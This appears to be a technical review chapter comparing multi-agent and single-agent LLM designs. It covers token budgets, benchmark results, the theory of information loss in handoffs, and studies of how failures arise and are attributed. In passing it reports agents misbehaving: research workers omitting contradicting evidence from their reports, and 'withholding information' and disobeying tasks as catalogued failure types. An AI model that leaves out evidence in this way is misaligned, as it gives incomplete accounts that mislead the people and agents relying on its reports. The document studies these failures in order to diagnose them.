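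Suppose a worker finds a company web page from March that lists nine directors, and a news story from June about one of them resigning. The worker relies on the company's page and reports nine names. The lead agent receives the names in the right format, with no mention of the resignation. The citation agent then finds all nine on the March page. The final answer is out of date, even though a person can read what each step produced.

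The lead agent doesn't see the pages a worker read and set aside, the searches that found nothing, or any doubts the worker left out of its report. This is deliberate, because the workers must condense what they read for the system to cover so much material. But the lead agent can't tell whether a worker found no contrary evidence or found some and left it out. Zhao's workers usually failed to report both sides of a contradiction they had found.

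| Output | What a person or program can check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Whether it covers the whole question | A wrong assumption about what the user wants |
| Assignments | Gaps, overlaps, number of workers | A term that two workers will interpret differently |
| Workers' reports | Format, missing companies, dates of sources | Evidence that a worker left out |
| Citations | Whether the cited page supports the claim | A newer page that contradicts it |

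The plan and the assignments take the least computation to check, because the workers haven't started yet. In the board-member example, code could confirm that each company appears in exactly one assignment. But a reviewer would have to read the worker's trace or repeat the search to find the missing resignation.

As a partial remedy, Anthropic suggests that workers save outputs such as code, reports and charts in full to a file and give the lead agent only a short reference to it, so no agent has to copy or summarise the content on the way. A worker could save a table of every director with the source and date of each entry. That would preserve more detail for a reviewer, but the resignation would still be missing unless the worker had recorded it.

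### The gain and the token bill

On Anthropic's internal research test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, so if the single agent had scored 40%, the system would have scored about 76%. Anthropic doesn't give the two scores or the number of questions, and both models date from 2025.

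The system also used far more tokens. By Anthropic's figures, an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many. A multi-agent system therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

Anthropic also analysed scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in scores, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Anthropic sees this as support for its design, because a system with several contexts can use more tokens than one context can hold.

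But a correlation between tokens and scores can't separate the benefit of splitting the work from the benefit of using more tokens, which would take a comparison at equal token budgets. Token use also wasn't the only factor, since replacing Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 produced a larger gain than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget.

Running workers and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, compared with early versions that searched one step at a time. However, Anthropic later wrote that multi-agent systems often take longer overall than a single agent because they do much more computing, and that their main benefit is thoroughness.

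### Early failures, traces and restarts

Early versions of the lead agent sometimes created 50 workers for a simple question. Agents searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist, distracted each other with constant updates, and kept working after they had enough material. The engineers found many of these faults by running the system's exact prompts and tools in a simulation and watching each step.

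Vague assignments caused some of the waste. When the lead agent wrote only "research the semiconductor shortage", one worker studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. A person reading those assignments could have spotted the problem before any search began, because they didn't divide the subject or name a period. The engineers changed the lead agent's prompt so that the agent wrote fuller instructions.

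Anthropic began testing with about 20 realistic questions, which was enough because early changes had large effects. A single model call graded each answer on its facts, citations, completeness, sources and use of tools. The graders looked mainly at results, because two good runs can take different paths and there is no single correct list of steps.

Human testers found that the agents consistently chose web pages written to rank highly in search engines over better sources that ranked lower, such as academic papers and personal blogs. The automated tests had missed this fault. Adding advice about source quality to the prompts helped.

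After launch, users complained that agents missed obvious information. The engineers couldn't tell whether the agents were writing bad queries, choosing poor sources or running into broken tools, so they added full tracing of live runs, which let them diagnose the causes. They also monitor patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions, without reading individual conversations, to protect privacy. This monitoring could show that the lead agent had started 50 workers for a simple question, but not that a report had left out a resignation.

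Repeating a long run is expensive, so the software saves checkpoints and resumes from where an error occurred. It also retries failed operations and notifies an agent when a tool isn't working, so that the agent can try another approach. Updates are difficult too, because agents may be at any stage of a run when engineers release new code. Anthropic therefore runs the old and new versions side by side and gradually moves traffic to the new one.

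In the version Anthropic described, the lead agent waited for a whole batch of workers to finish before continuing. It couldn't redirect a worker that had gone off course, and one slow worker could delay everything. The wait does give the programmer an obvious place for a gate, after the reports arrive and before the lead agent uses them.

### Cognition's objection

The day before Anthropic's article appeared, Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025), an argument against such systems. Yan imagines asking for a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One worker builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. The last agent then has to combine the mismatched parts.

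Giving both workers the original request may not be enough, because important details may be in a long conversation or in the results of earlier tool calls, so Yan recommends sharing full traces. Even then, workers running in parallel can't see each other's choices, so the bird and the background may have different visual styles. Every action involves small, unwritten decisions, and Yan argues that conflicts between them make the result fragile. Yan recommends defaulting to one agent that works through the task in order, with a separate model to compress the history if it gets too long.

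Yan offers an argument and examples but no experiment. The argument is strongest for tasks whose parts have to fit together, and weaker for tasks such as listing directors, where the results are easy to join. Anthropic largely agreed about the limits of multi-agent systems, advising against them where agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, which it said applies to most coding tasks. Research workers can still make conflicting decisions. For example, one might list a director who has announced a departure, while another leaves such people out. The lead agent can prevent this by defining "board member" in every assignment, but only if it anticipates the problem.

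Cognition revised its position in April 2026. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that several agents can work well together if only one of them writes and the others contribute advice or information. In one setup, a second agent reviews Devin's code. It finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe, and works best when it starts without any of Devin's context. This departs from the earlier advice to share everything, although Devin still uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to decide which of the reviewer's comments matter.

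Cognition also lets a manager agent divide large jobs among child agents. Managers tended to give overly detailed instructions despite having little context on the code, and to write as if the children had the same context they did. The children didn't pass on discoveries that affected each other's work unless engineers set them up to do so. Yan says Cognition is still improving all of this, and calls unstructured swarms of negotiating agents "mostly a distraction". These are the company's reports about its own product, and they include no measured comparison with a single agent.

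### Agents as tools and agents as peers

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) makes a similar distinction. Agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a defined input (a prompt) and a defined output (a reply or a file). They have more trouble as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The claim about tool-like agents is Anthropic's general observation, since most of the study's experiments tested agents as peers.

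In one experiment, groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 code changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few were accepted into the shared program, and many conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted. The conflicts support Yan's worry about parallel writers, at least for the older models. Appointing one agent as chief executive to assign the work made little difference, and all the games were bad.

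Another experiment tested whether groups could combine facts that no single member had. Suppose, for example, that four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three points in favour of Ann, and each also knows a different point in favour of Ben. Each agent alone has more points for Ann, but together they have four for Ben and three for Ann. If the points count equally, Ben is the better choice, but the group will find this out only if the agents share their private facts and take each other's seriously.

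Anthropic tested each model on 400 such decisions, on subjects such as hiring, investment and buying property. The four agents discussed the options and then voted. The majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents, compared with 17% to 36% in groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

Anthropic's research system uses a lead agent instead of a vote, so these percentages don't apply to it directly. But the same loss could occur if each worker returned only a recommendation. Three recommendations for Ann and none for Ben would look decisive, even if the workers' combined facts favoured Ben. The lead agent has a chance to notice this if workers also report the facts behind their conclusions, including any that count against those conclusions.

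Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". When agents were free to write fiction about anything, they repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a group told to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, even though they could talk to each other.

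Workers with the same model and similar instructions may therefore run the same searches and rely on the same sources, as the early research agents did with pages written for search engines. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, as with repeated votes. Different assignments give the workers different contexts, which should reduce the duplication but won't remove a bias that comes from the model itself.

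Coordination can still be useful when the parts are independent. Anthropic had 45 Mythos Preview agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and gave them a shared forum for coordinating. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents, each sent to a particular part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the areas the separate agents searched. Within those areas, the two methods used roughly the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the methods complemented each other.

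### When to split and when to merge

In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used three to ten times as many tokens as single agents on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens came from repeated context, messages between agents and summaries for handoffs. Some teams spent months building elaborate systems, then found that a better prompt for a single agent worked equally well.

Anthropic advises dividing a job by the context each part needs rather than by role. In a support system, for example, looking up an order may return more than 2,000 tokens of purchase history, but the agent diagnosing a fault needs only 50 to 100 of them. A separate worker can read the history and return the order's status and date. Research on Asian and European markets can also be split between workers, since neither task needs the other's context.

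Anthropic hasn't been entirely consistent in warning against division by role. *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to its coding tool, recommends separate subagents for designing, implementing and testing when the handoffs are clear, but advises keeping sequential work in one session when each step needs the full output of the step before. The choice seems to depend on whether a short specification is enough for the next agent, which a team can test by comparing results with and without the full history.

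By October 2026, Anthropic was advising many businesses to merge their subagents back into the main agent. *Building agents* (2026), by Diane Sarkis, describes companies where each team had built its own subagent, so the system copied the organisation chart. One company's customer-facing agent had about a dozen specialist subagents, which made its replies slow and inconsistent in style.

The recommended replacement is a single agent that sees short descriptions of its tools and skills (packaged instructions for particular jobs) and loads the full text only when needed. This weakens a common argument for splitting work among agents, that an agent with too many tools picks the wrong ones. In comparisons at several businesses, such an agent frequently produced better results than subagents or one huge prompt, often at lower cost. Anthropic reports that one customer found it about twice as fast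 as the customer's multi-agent system. Anthropic hasn't named the customers or published the quality scores, so outsiders can't tell how large or how general the improvement was.

Anthropic still cites its own research system as a good use of subagents. It recommends them when a full context measurably harms a single agent's work, when tasks can run in parallel and their contexts aren't needed afterwards, or when an agent struggles with its tools or with conflicting instructions.

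Anthropic recommends that teams merging subagents start with about ten test tasks that have known good results, according to *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, a German summary of the advice (Cornelißen, 2026). The main agent first takes over the conversation and calls the existing subagents as tools, which provides a baseline. The team then merges one subagent at a time, starting with those that wait for each other's results or use the same data. After each change, the team compares results on individual tasks as well as the total score. It runs each task more than once, because in one example a fault appeared in only one of two runs.

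Merging can remove a useful step without anyone noticing. In an example from Cornelißen, a support agent became faster after the merge but began answering a question about a delivery date itself instead of asking the shipping specialist to look the date up. The reply might look equally convincing either way. A trace of the tool calls would show the missing lookup, and code could block any reply that gives a delivery date without a lookup.

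## One agent against several at equal budgets

Anthropic's research system outperformed a single agent but used nearly four times as many tokens. The single agent could have used the extra tokens to think longer, or to generate several answers and take a vote.

Token use grows quickly in a debate, for example, where several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Five copies debating for two rounds make ten calls. In the second round, each copy also reads the other four answers, which adds 20 answers' worth of reading in total. If an answer makes up half the tokens in a call without debate, this reading uses as many tokens as ten more such calls, so the whole debate uses as many as 20. In general, K agents debating for T rounds use as many tokens as KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r calls without debate, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in such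 a call.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-analysed an earlier study of such debates, which covered 14 pairings of a model with a test. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate 71.5%, and a majority vote over the five first-round answers, given before any debate, 74.7%. The vote was more accurate than the debate and used less compute, because it needs only the first half of the debate.

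A comparison with unequal budgets can still show that extra agents gained nothing, if a single agent does at least as well without using more. Better results from several agents can be attributed to the design only if the single agent's budget was at least as large. It also matters what the researchers hold equal, since designs can differ in calls, tokens, money and time. Fu and colleagues gave all their designs the same step limits, but the designs still made different numbers of calls and used different numbers of tokens.

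### Five designs on six benchmarks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the largest comparison of this kind. Their revised paper covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), up from 180 in the first version. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Besides a single agent, they tested four designs:

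- **Independent.** Three agents work separately, and a last step joins their outputs.
- **Centralised.** An orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralised.** Three agents debate for three rounds.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the workers, who can also message each other.

The table gives average success rates across the models. The figures marked "about" come from the percentage changes that Kim and colleagues report.

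| Benchmark | Single agent | Best of the four | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% | Independent, about 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% | Independent, about 21% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% | Centralised, 27.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% | Independent, 44.4% |
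| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% | Independent, 17.0% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% | Independent, about 56% |

The best multi-agent result, on Finance Agent, was 80.8% above the single agent's score (a gain of 28 percentage points), and the worst, on PlanCraft, was 70.0% below it (a loss of 40 points). Across all results, several agents did 0.3% worse than one on average.

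The traces suggest why the two benchmarks differ. On a finance question about a merger, the single agent searched one source after another, starting with the news and then company filings, without examining any in depth. In the centralised design, one worker covered news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effect on operations. None needed the others' results, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

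PlanCraft tasks have no separate parts for several agents to work on. To make a diorite wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall, all in three turns. The centralised design assigned the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The recipe lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so the first two workers only added messages to read.

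### Whether the budgets were equal

Kim and colleagues state that they matched the designs on total iterations (turns of an agent's loop) and on reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with this. The single agent was limited to 10 iterations, while the centralised design allowed up to 45 (three workers with three iterations each per round, for up to five rounds), not counting the orchestrator's. On average, the single agent took 7.2 turns and the centralised design took 27.7.

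The two designs succeeded about equally often overall (46.6% and 46.3%), but the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per token, so the centralised design must have used about three times as many tokens. The designs therefore did not have equal resources, though their reasoning tokens could still have been equal if the centralised design used the extra tokens for messages and rereading earlier text.

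The PlanCraft result still holds, because several agents working together did worse than a single agent despite apparently having more turns. The finance gain is less certain, because a single agent with 45 iterations might have read more filings. However, its average of 7.2 turns suggests that it often stopped before reaching its limit of 10.

### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts success from the model, the task and the design. Leaving aside a small term for duplicated work, the predicted effect of adding agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.17, a single-agent success rate of about 45%. Above that rate, the equation predicts that adding agents makes results worse.

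The idea is plausible, since there is less room for improvement when a single agent already succeeds, while the coordination overhead stays the same. But the data don't determine the threshold precisely. The estimate of 0.040 has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, and varying only this estimate across its interval moves the threshold from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

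The −0.236 estimate is also uncertain. Results on the same benchmark tend to resemble one another, and when the researchers allowed for this, the term was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). They describe the saturation effect as their most robust finding, but the term that remained significant (p = 0.004) is a different one, which shows that other designs also do well on tasks where a single agent does well.

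The rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where each case is one model on one benchmark. However, the test used only 20 tasks from each benchmark, so a typical score is uncertain by about 20 points either way. WorkBench is an exception to the rule, because the decentralised design beat the single agent there even though the single agent had its highest score on that benchmark.

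The equation explains 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373) on combinations held out of the fitting. A much simpler equation that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the measurements of messages, overhead and duplicated work add very little.

The full equation correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out combinations, but these came from the same benchmarks and models as the data used to fit it. For three newer models doing web research, it predicted the hybrid design every time, but that design was never the best.

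| Model | Single agent | Hybrid | Best multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 39% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 44% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 40% | 48% |

### What the error figures measure

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold and centralised ones 4.4-fold. They estimated these figures from the tokens in the traces, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The figures can't be ratios of failed tasks, because the single agent failed 53.4% of the time and no design could have failed even twice as often.

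For whole tasks, they estimate that the error rate rises to roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. Based on the overall success rates, the centralised design failed 53.7% of the time, almost exactly as often as the single agent, and the independent design failed 63.0% of the time, or 1.18 times as often as the single agent. In the fitted equation, the amplification figure had no significant effect of its own on success (p = 0.658).

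The independent design also had no way to catch mistakes. The researchers had its last step join the three outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence about parallel agents in general, because a programmer would normally have code count the votes or a model choose among the answers. Joining the outputs may also partly explain the 70.0% drop on PlanCraft, where three separate plans for moving the same blocks can't sensibly be combined into one.

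### Matching the thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more directly by capping thinking tokens. These are the tokens a model uses to reason, not counting prompts and final answers. A single agent could use the whole budget in one call, while a multi-agent system had to divide it among its agents.

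Tran and Kiela tested four models on multi-hop questions, where each answer depends on a chain of facts. An invented example is "In what year did the university open where the architect of this museum studied?" The questions came from two public sets, FRAMES and the four-step questions in MuSiQue. The models were Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had no tools and answered from memory.

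The study covered five multi-agent designs. The sequential design was the closest to a single agent: a planner lists the steps, one agent carries out each step in order, and a last agent gives the answer. In the "roles" design, two agents try to answer, a third collects facts and a fourth looks for pitfalls. In the "ensemble", several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer. The table shows average accuracy over the four models and two sets for the sequential design and three others.

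| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Debate | Roles | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.7% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

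The single agent has the highest average score at every cap except the smallest, 100 tokens, where the models hardly reason. Part of the multi-agent lead at that cap also comes from exceeding it. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8% as a single agent, with 84 reported thinking tokens, and 65.4% in the sequential design, with 281.

At the largest caps, every multi-agent design except the sequential one nearly matches the single agent's accuracy, but uses more tokens. With a cap of 10,000 tokens, Qwen answered the MuSiQue questions using an average of 1,462 thinking tokens as a single agent, 4,465 in a debate and 6,230 in an ensemble. The single agent was right 27.1% of the time and the other two about 24.5%. Since the single agent used the fewest tokens, unequal token use can't explain its lead.

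### Where the single agent lost

Tran and Kiela conclude that the single agent is the best design, or statistically tied with the best, at every cap above 100 tokens. This is true of the averages but not of every model. On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in a debate than as a single agent at every cap. At 5,000 tokens, the debate answered 47.0% of the questions correctly and the single agent 41.9%.

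The difference in token use may explain that gap. By Gemini's count, the debate used 4,644 thinking tokens and the single agent used 1,526, well below its cap. When the researchers asked the single agent to consider several readings of the question before answering, it used 2,260 tokens and its accuracy rose to 45.5%. Debate may therefore help partly by making a model use some of the budget it would otherwise leave unused.

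Gemini's thinking-token counts are unreliable, though. The cap is only a guide for the Gemini models, and in one case the reported average for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 1,687 thinking tokens when the visible reasoning came to about 359. At caps of 500 and 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Pro's debates used fewer thinking tokens than the single agent by the reported count, but about twice as many by the visible text. The debates were more accurate at both caps, but whether they had the larger budget depends on which count is used.

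The claim of a tie also depends on confidence intervals that look too narrow. With MuSiQue's 1,175 questions, a score around 42% has a margin of nearly three points either way. The printed intervals are often much narrower, and at least one doesn't contain its own score (45.8%, with an interval from 46.1% to 47.7%). Gaps of a point or two in these results are therefore weak evidence of a real difference. But some gaps are far larger. At 2,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the DeepSeek model was right 41.8% of the time as a single agent and 32.7% in the sequential design.

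The two designs also tended to fail on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cap of 1,000, the single agent got 124 MuSiQue questions right that the sequential design got wrong, and the reverse happened on 72. The sequential agents considered about twice as many people, places and other things, which sometimes turned up the answer but often led them away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the sequential agents' reasoning contained the correct answer but their final reply did not.

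### The data processing inequality

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that the last agent in a multi-agent system receives instead. The argument has three steps:

1. The other agents write M using only C, so M can't reveal anything about Y that C doesn't.
2. Anybody who has C could write the same messages and then answer exactly as the last agent would.
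3. The best possible answer from C is therefore right at least as often as the best possible answer from M.

By the data processing inequality, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I is the amount of information one thing gives about another. Rewriting information can lose some of it but can't add any. The decomposition tax is a measured loss of this kind.

The inequality has no term for the budget. It compares the best possible use of C with the best possible use of M, but a real model may need thousands of tokens to work out an answer that its context already implies. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that exchanging messages is one way to use those tokens, so only an experiment can show whether a debate or a vote will do better with the same token budget.

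Tran and Kiela's experiment also did not test the inequality directly, because the agents' messages added to the original question instead of replacing it. Each agent in their sequential design received the question, the full plan and the earlier agents' outputs, so later agents lacked only the earlier agents' private reasoning.

### When workers bring in new material

The first step of the argument fails if a worker adds something that wasn't in C, such as a web page or the result of running a program. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, cite a more general theorem that a network of agents can't beat one ideal decision-maker with the same information unless the network receives new signals from outside.

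Tran and Kiela excluded tools, so their results don't show how a single agent would compare with a research system such as Anthropic's. But a single agent with a search tool can fetch the same web pages as the workers. Those pages then become part of the context C, and the same argument applies. The workers keep an advantage only if together they can read more than a single agent could read and use.

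Splitting material between agents when one could easily read it all is a bad idea, at least with a weak model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a test similar to Anthropic's group decisions, with four candidates and five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The four criteria that all the copies saw favoured the wrong candidate. Six others favoured the right one, but each copy saw only two of them. After a debate, the group chose correctly 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing. A single call with all the criteria was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate. All five copies mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of cases.

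The debate beat a vote among agents who saw the same partial evidence but didn't talk. The vote was right 1.0% of the time on about the same budget. The exchange of evidence may not explain the difference, because the group was right even more often, 24.8% of the time, when the researcher replaced the messages with ones from unrelated cases.

### When one agent can't use its whole context

The argument also assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context. To test what happens when it can't, Tran and Kiela damaged Qwen's reasoning text before the model answered. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still led the sequential design, 24.3% to 21.7%, but when they replaced 70%, it fell behind, 20.0% to 22.5%. Masking 70% of the tokens also reversed the order, by a smaller margin. Adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences did not reverse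 it.

Random tokens don't closely resemble a real long document. Anchan and Sen tested ordinary long contexts with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with public weights. The model had to keep a running balance through a ledger of 20, 50 or 100 transactions, each about 400 tokens long. Some transactions cancelled or released an earlier one and gave only its reference number, so the model had to look up the amount in the earlier entry.

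A single agent worked through the whole ledger in one conversation. In the split version, a new agent took over after every five transactions, with a note from the previous agent. The table shows the share of 100 ledgers with the correct final balance and the average number of tokens generated per ledger, including the notes.

| Transactions | Single agent right | Split version right | Tokens, single agent | Tokens, split version |
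|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% | 806 | 1,611 |
| 50 | 4% | 18% | 2,873 | 4,797 |
| 100 | 0% | 10% | 10,046 | 10,195 |

The single agent got 2.7% of transactions wrong when its context was under 2,000 tokens, and 71% once it passed 36,000. On the shorter ledgers, the split version generated up to twice as many tokens, which might explain its lead there. At 100 transactions, both versions generated about the same number and the single agent read ten times as much input, so extra tokens can't explain the split version's lead.

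The notes suited the task unusually well because they listed the balance, every amount on hold and the last twelve transactions, and no transaction referred back more than twelve places. Few real jobs make it so clear what the next agent will need. A short program could also keep the balance without any errors.

Anchan and Sen work out how long a task must be before splitting pays. Suppose each step adds k tokens to the single agent's context, and each token of context raises the chance of an error by λ. In the split version, a fresh agent does each step, starting from a note of s tokens, and each handoff adds an error chance of h. Over L steps, the single agent's context is longer by kL/2 − s tokens on average at the steps that follow a handoff. For small error rates, splitting therefore wins when λ(kL/2 − s) is greater than h, which gives:

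L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

With k = 400, s = 300, h = 2% and λ = 5 in a million, the right side is 21.5, so splitting is better from 22 steps. If a longer context does no harm, λ is zero and splitting is never better. Tran and Kiela's argument covers this case. Anchan and Sen used error rates measured separately on the ledger task to predict that splitting would become better at about 10 transactions. They didn't test any ledger shorter than 20 transactions, so they confirmed which version is better on long ledgers but not the length at which splitting becomes better.

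The gain comes from the fresh context, not from having several agents. A single agent could get the same benefit if its software cleared the conversation every five transactions and kept only the note.

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) reports a larger gain on a task with a similar difficulty, answering questions about investors whose transactions were scattered through long tables of prices. GPT-5 answered 57.0% of the questions correctly with a vote over several answers. Accuracy rose to 96.5% with an expert-designed system in which separate agents extracted and calculated each investor's results and code controlled the order. Anchan and Sen report that the expert's system cost about $555 to run and the vote about $478.

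Systems that designed their own division of the work gained at most 6.6 points on these questions, at roughly two to five times the cost of the vote. The expert's design didn't help GPT-4o, an older model, which still made too many mistakes in finding and calculating the figures. Splitting the work avoids the difficulty of a long context, but it doesn't help a model that fails at the individual steps.

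### Newer models

None of these experiments used a model from the second half of 2026. The newest model in Tran and Kiela's study was a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, which they ran on MuSiQue with no cap on thinking. It answered 49.1% of questions correctly as a single agent and 48.9% in the sequential design. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's paper appeared in November 2026, but its new experiments used only small models with public weights.

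Liu's text games included GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which both learned more as single agents, but the two designs had equal numbers of rounds, not tokens. Anchan and Sen's formula suggests that the single agent's advantage should extend to longer tasks as models get better at using long contexts, because λ falls. A team can check this for its own model by comparing the model's error rates early and late in a long run.

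## Finding the step that caused a failure

Multi-agent systems use more tokens than a single agent, but they leave a record of each agent's work, which should make a failed run easier to diagnose. Ought's developers found faulty steps by reading such records, although their chain was short and they knew the right answers. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies failures on a larger scale, using 1,642 traces from seven systems.

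### Fourteen types of failure

Expert annotators read 150 traces without a fixed set of faults in mind and grouped the failures they found into 14 types. A language model then used these types to label the full collection.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (a − e) / (1 − e), where a is the share of labels on which two annotators agree and e is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.88 between the human annotators and 0.77 between the model and the humans. If chance would produce 50% agreement, these values correspond to 94% and about 89% agreement.

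| Group | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Disobeying the task, disobeying the assigned role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, acting against one's own reasoning |
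| Verification | 24% | Stopping too early, checking too little, checking wrongly |

An earlier version of the paper gave the shares as 42%, 37% and 21%, and later works such as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quote those figures. The list also fits some systems better than others. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations require a shared process, so they don't arise when every agent holds its own context. These teams have other problems, such as never discovering what another agent can do.

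One of these faults may not have caused the failure of a run it appears in, because Cemri and colleagues also found some of them in successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the list of faults to three newer models. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checking appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% of failed runs and half of successful ones.

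Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the systems. ChatDev, whose agents play roles in a software company, succeeded on 25.0% of tasks before the repairs, 34.4% with better prompts, and 40.6% with a redesigned workflow. These percentages are consistent with a test of 32 programs, so the larger gain would be five programs. AG2's success rate rose by about 5 percentage points. Knowing the common types of failure helped only modestly, since ChatDev still failed most of its tasks after either repair.

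### The decisive error

A developer with a failed run needs to know which step to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset for testing whether language models can find that step. Its 184 failed runs come from 127 systems that answer real-world questions, mostly by searching the web and running code. A program designed 126 of the systems, and each contributed one run of at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, which people designed, and have between 5 and 130 steps.

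For each failed run, annotators had to find the *decisive error*. A mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, while leaving every earlier step unchanged, would have made the run succeed. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts.

This definition is somewhat unclear about what happens after step t. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". If that means correcting every later mistake too, fixing any mistake makes the run succeed, and the decisive error is the first mistake. If the later agents instead act on their own from the corrected state, some may still fail, so an early mistake may not be decisive.

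Three experts labelled the runs by reading the logs and, where necessary, visiting the web pages that an agent had used. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed these until they all agreed. The labels are therefore judgements about what a corrected run would have done.

### Three ways to search a log

Zhang and colleagues gave the same job to GPT-4o, using three methods:

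- **All at once.** The model reads the whole log and names the responsible agent and the step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it judges to be a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains. A log of 64 steps takes six decisions.

The table averages the results over short and long logs, with and without the right answer to the original question in the prompt.

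| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The paper's main accuracy figures, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from different methods. Reading the whole log at once helped the model identify the agent, but with this method it did worse than chance at identifying the step. On logs of 93 steps or more, all three methods had nearly zero accuracy in identifying the exact step.

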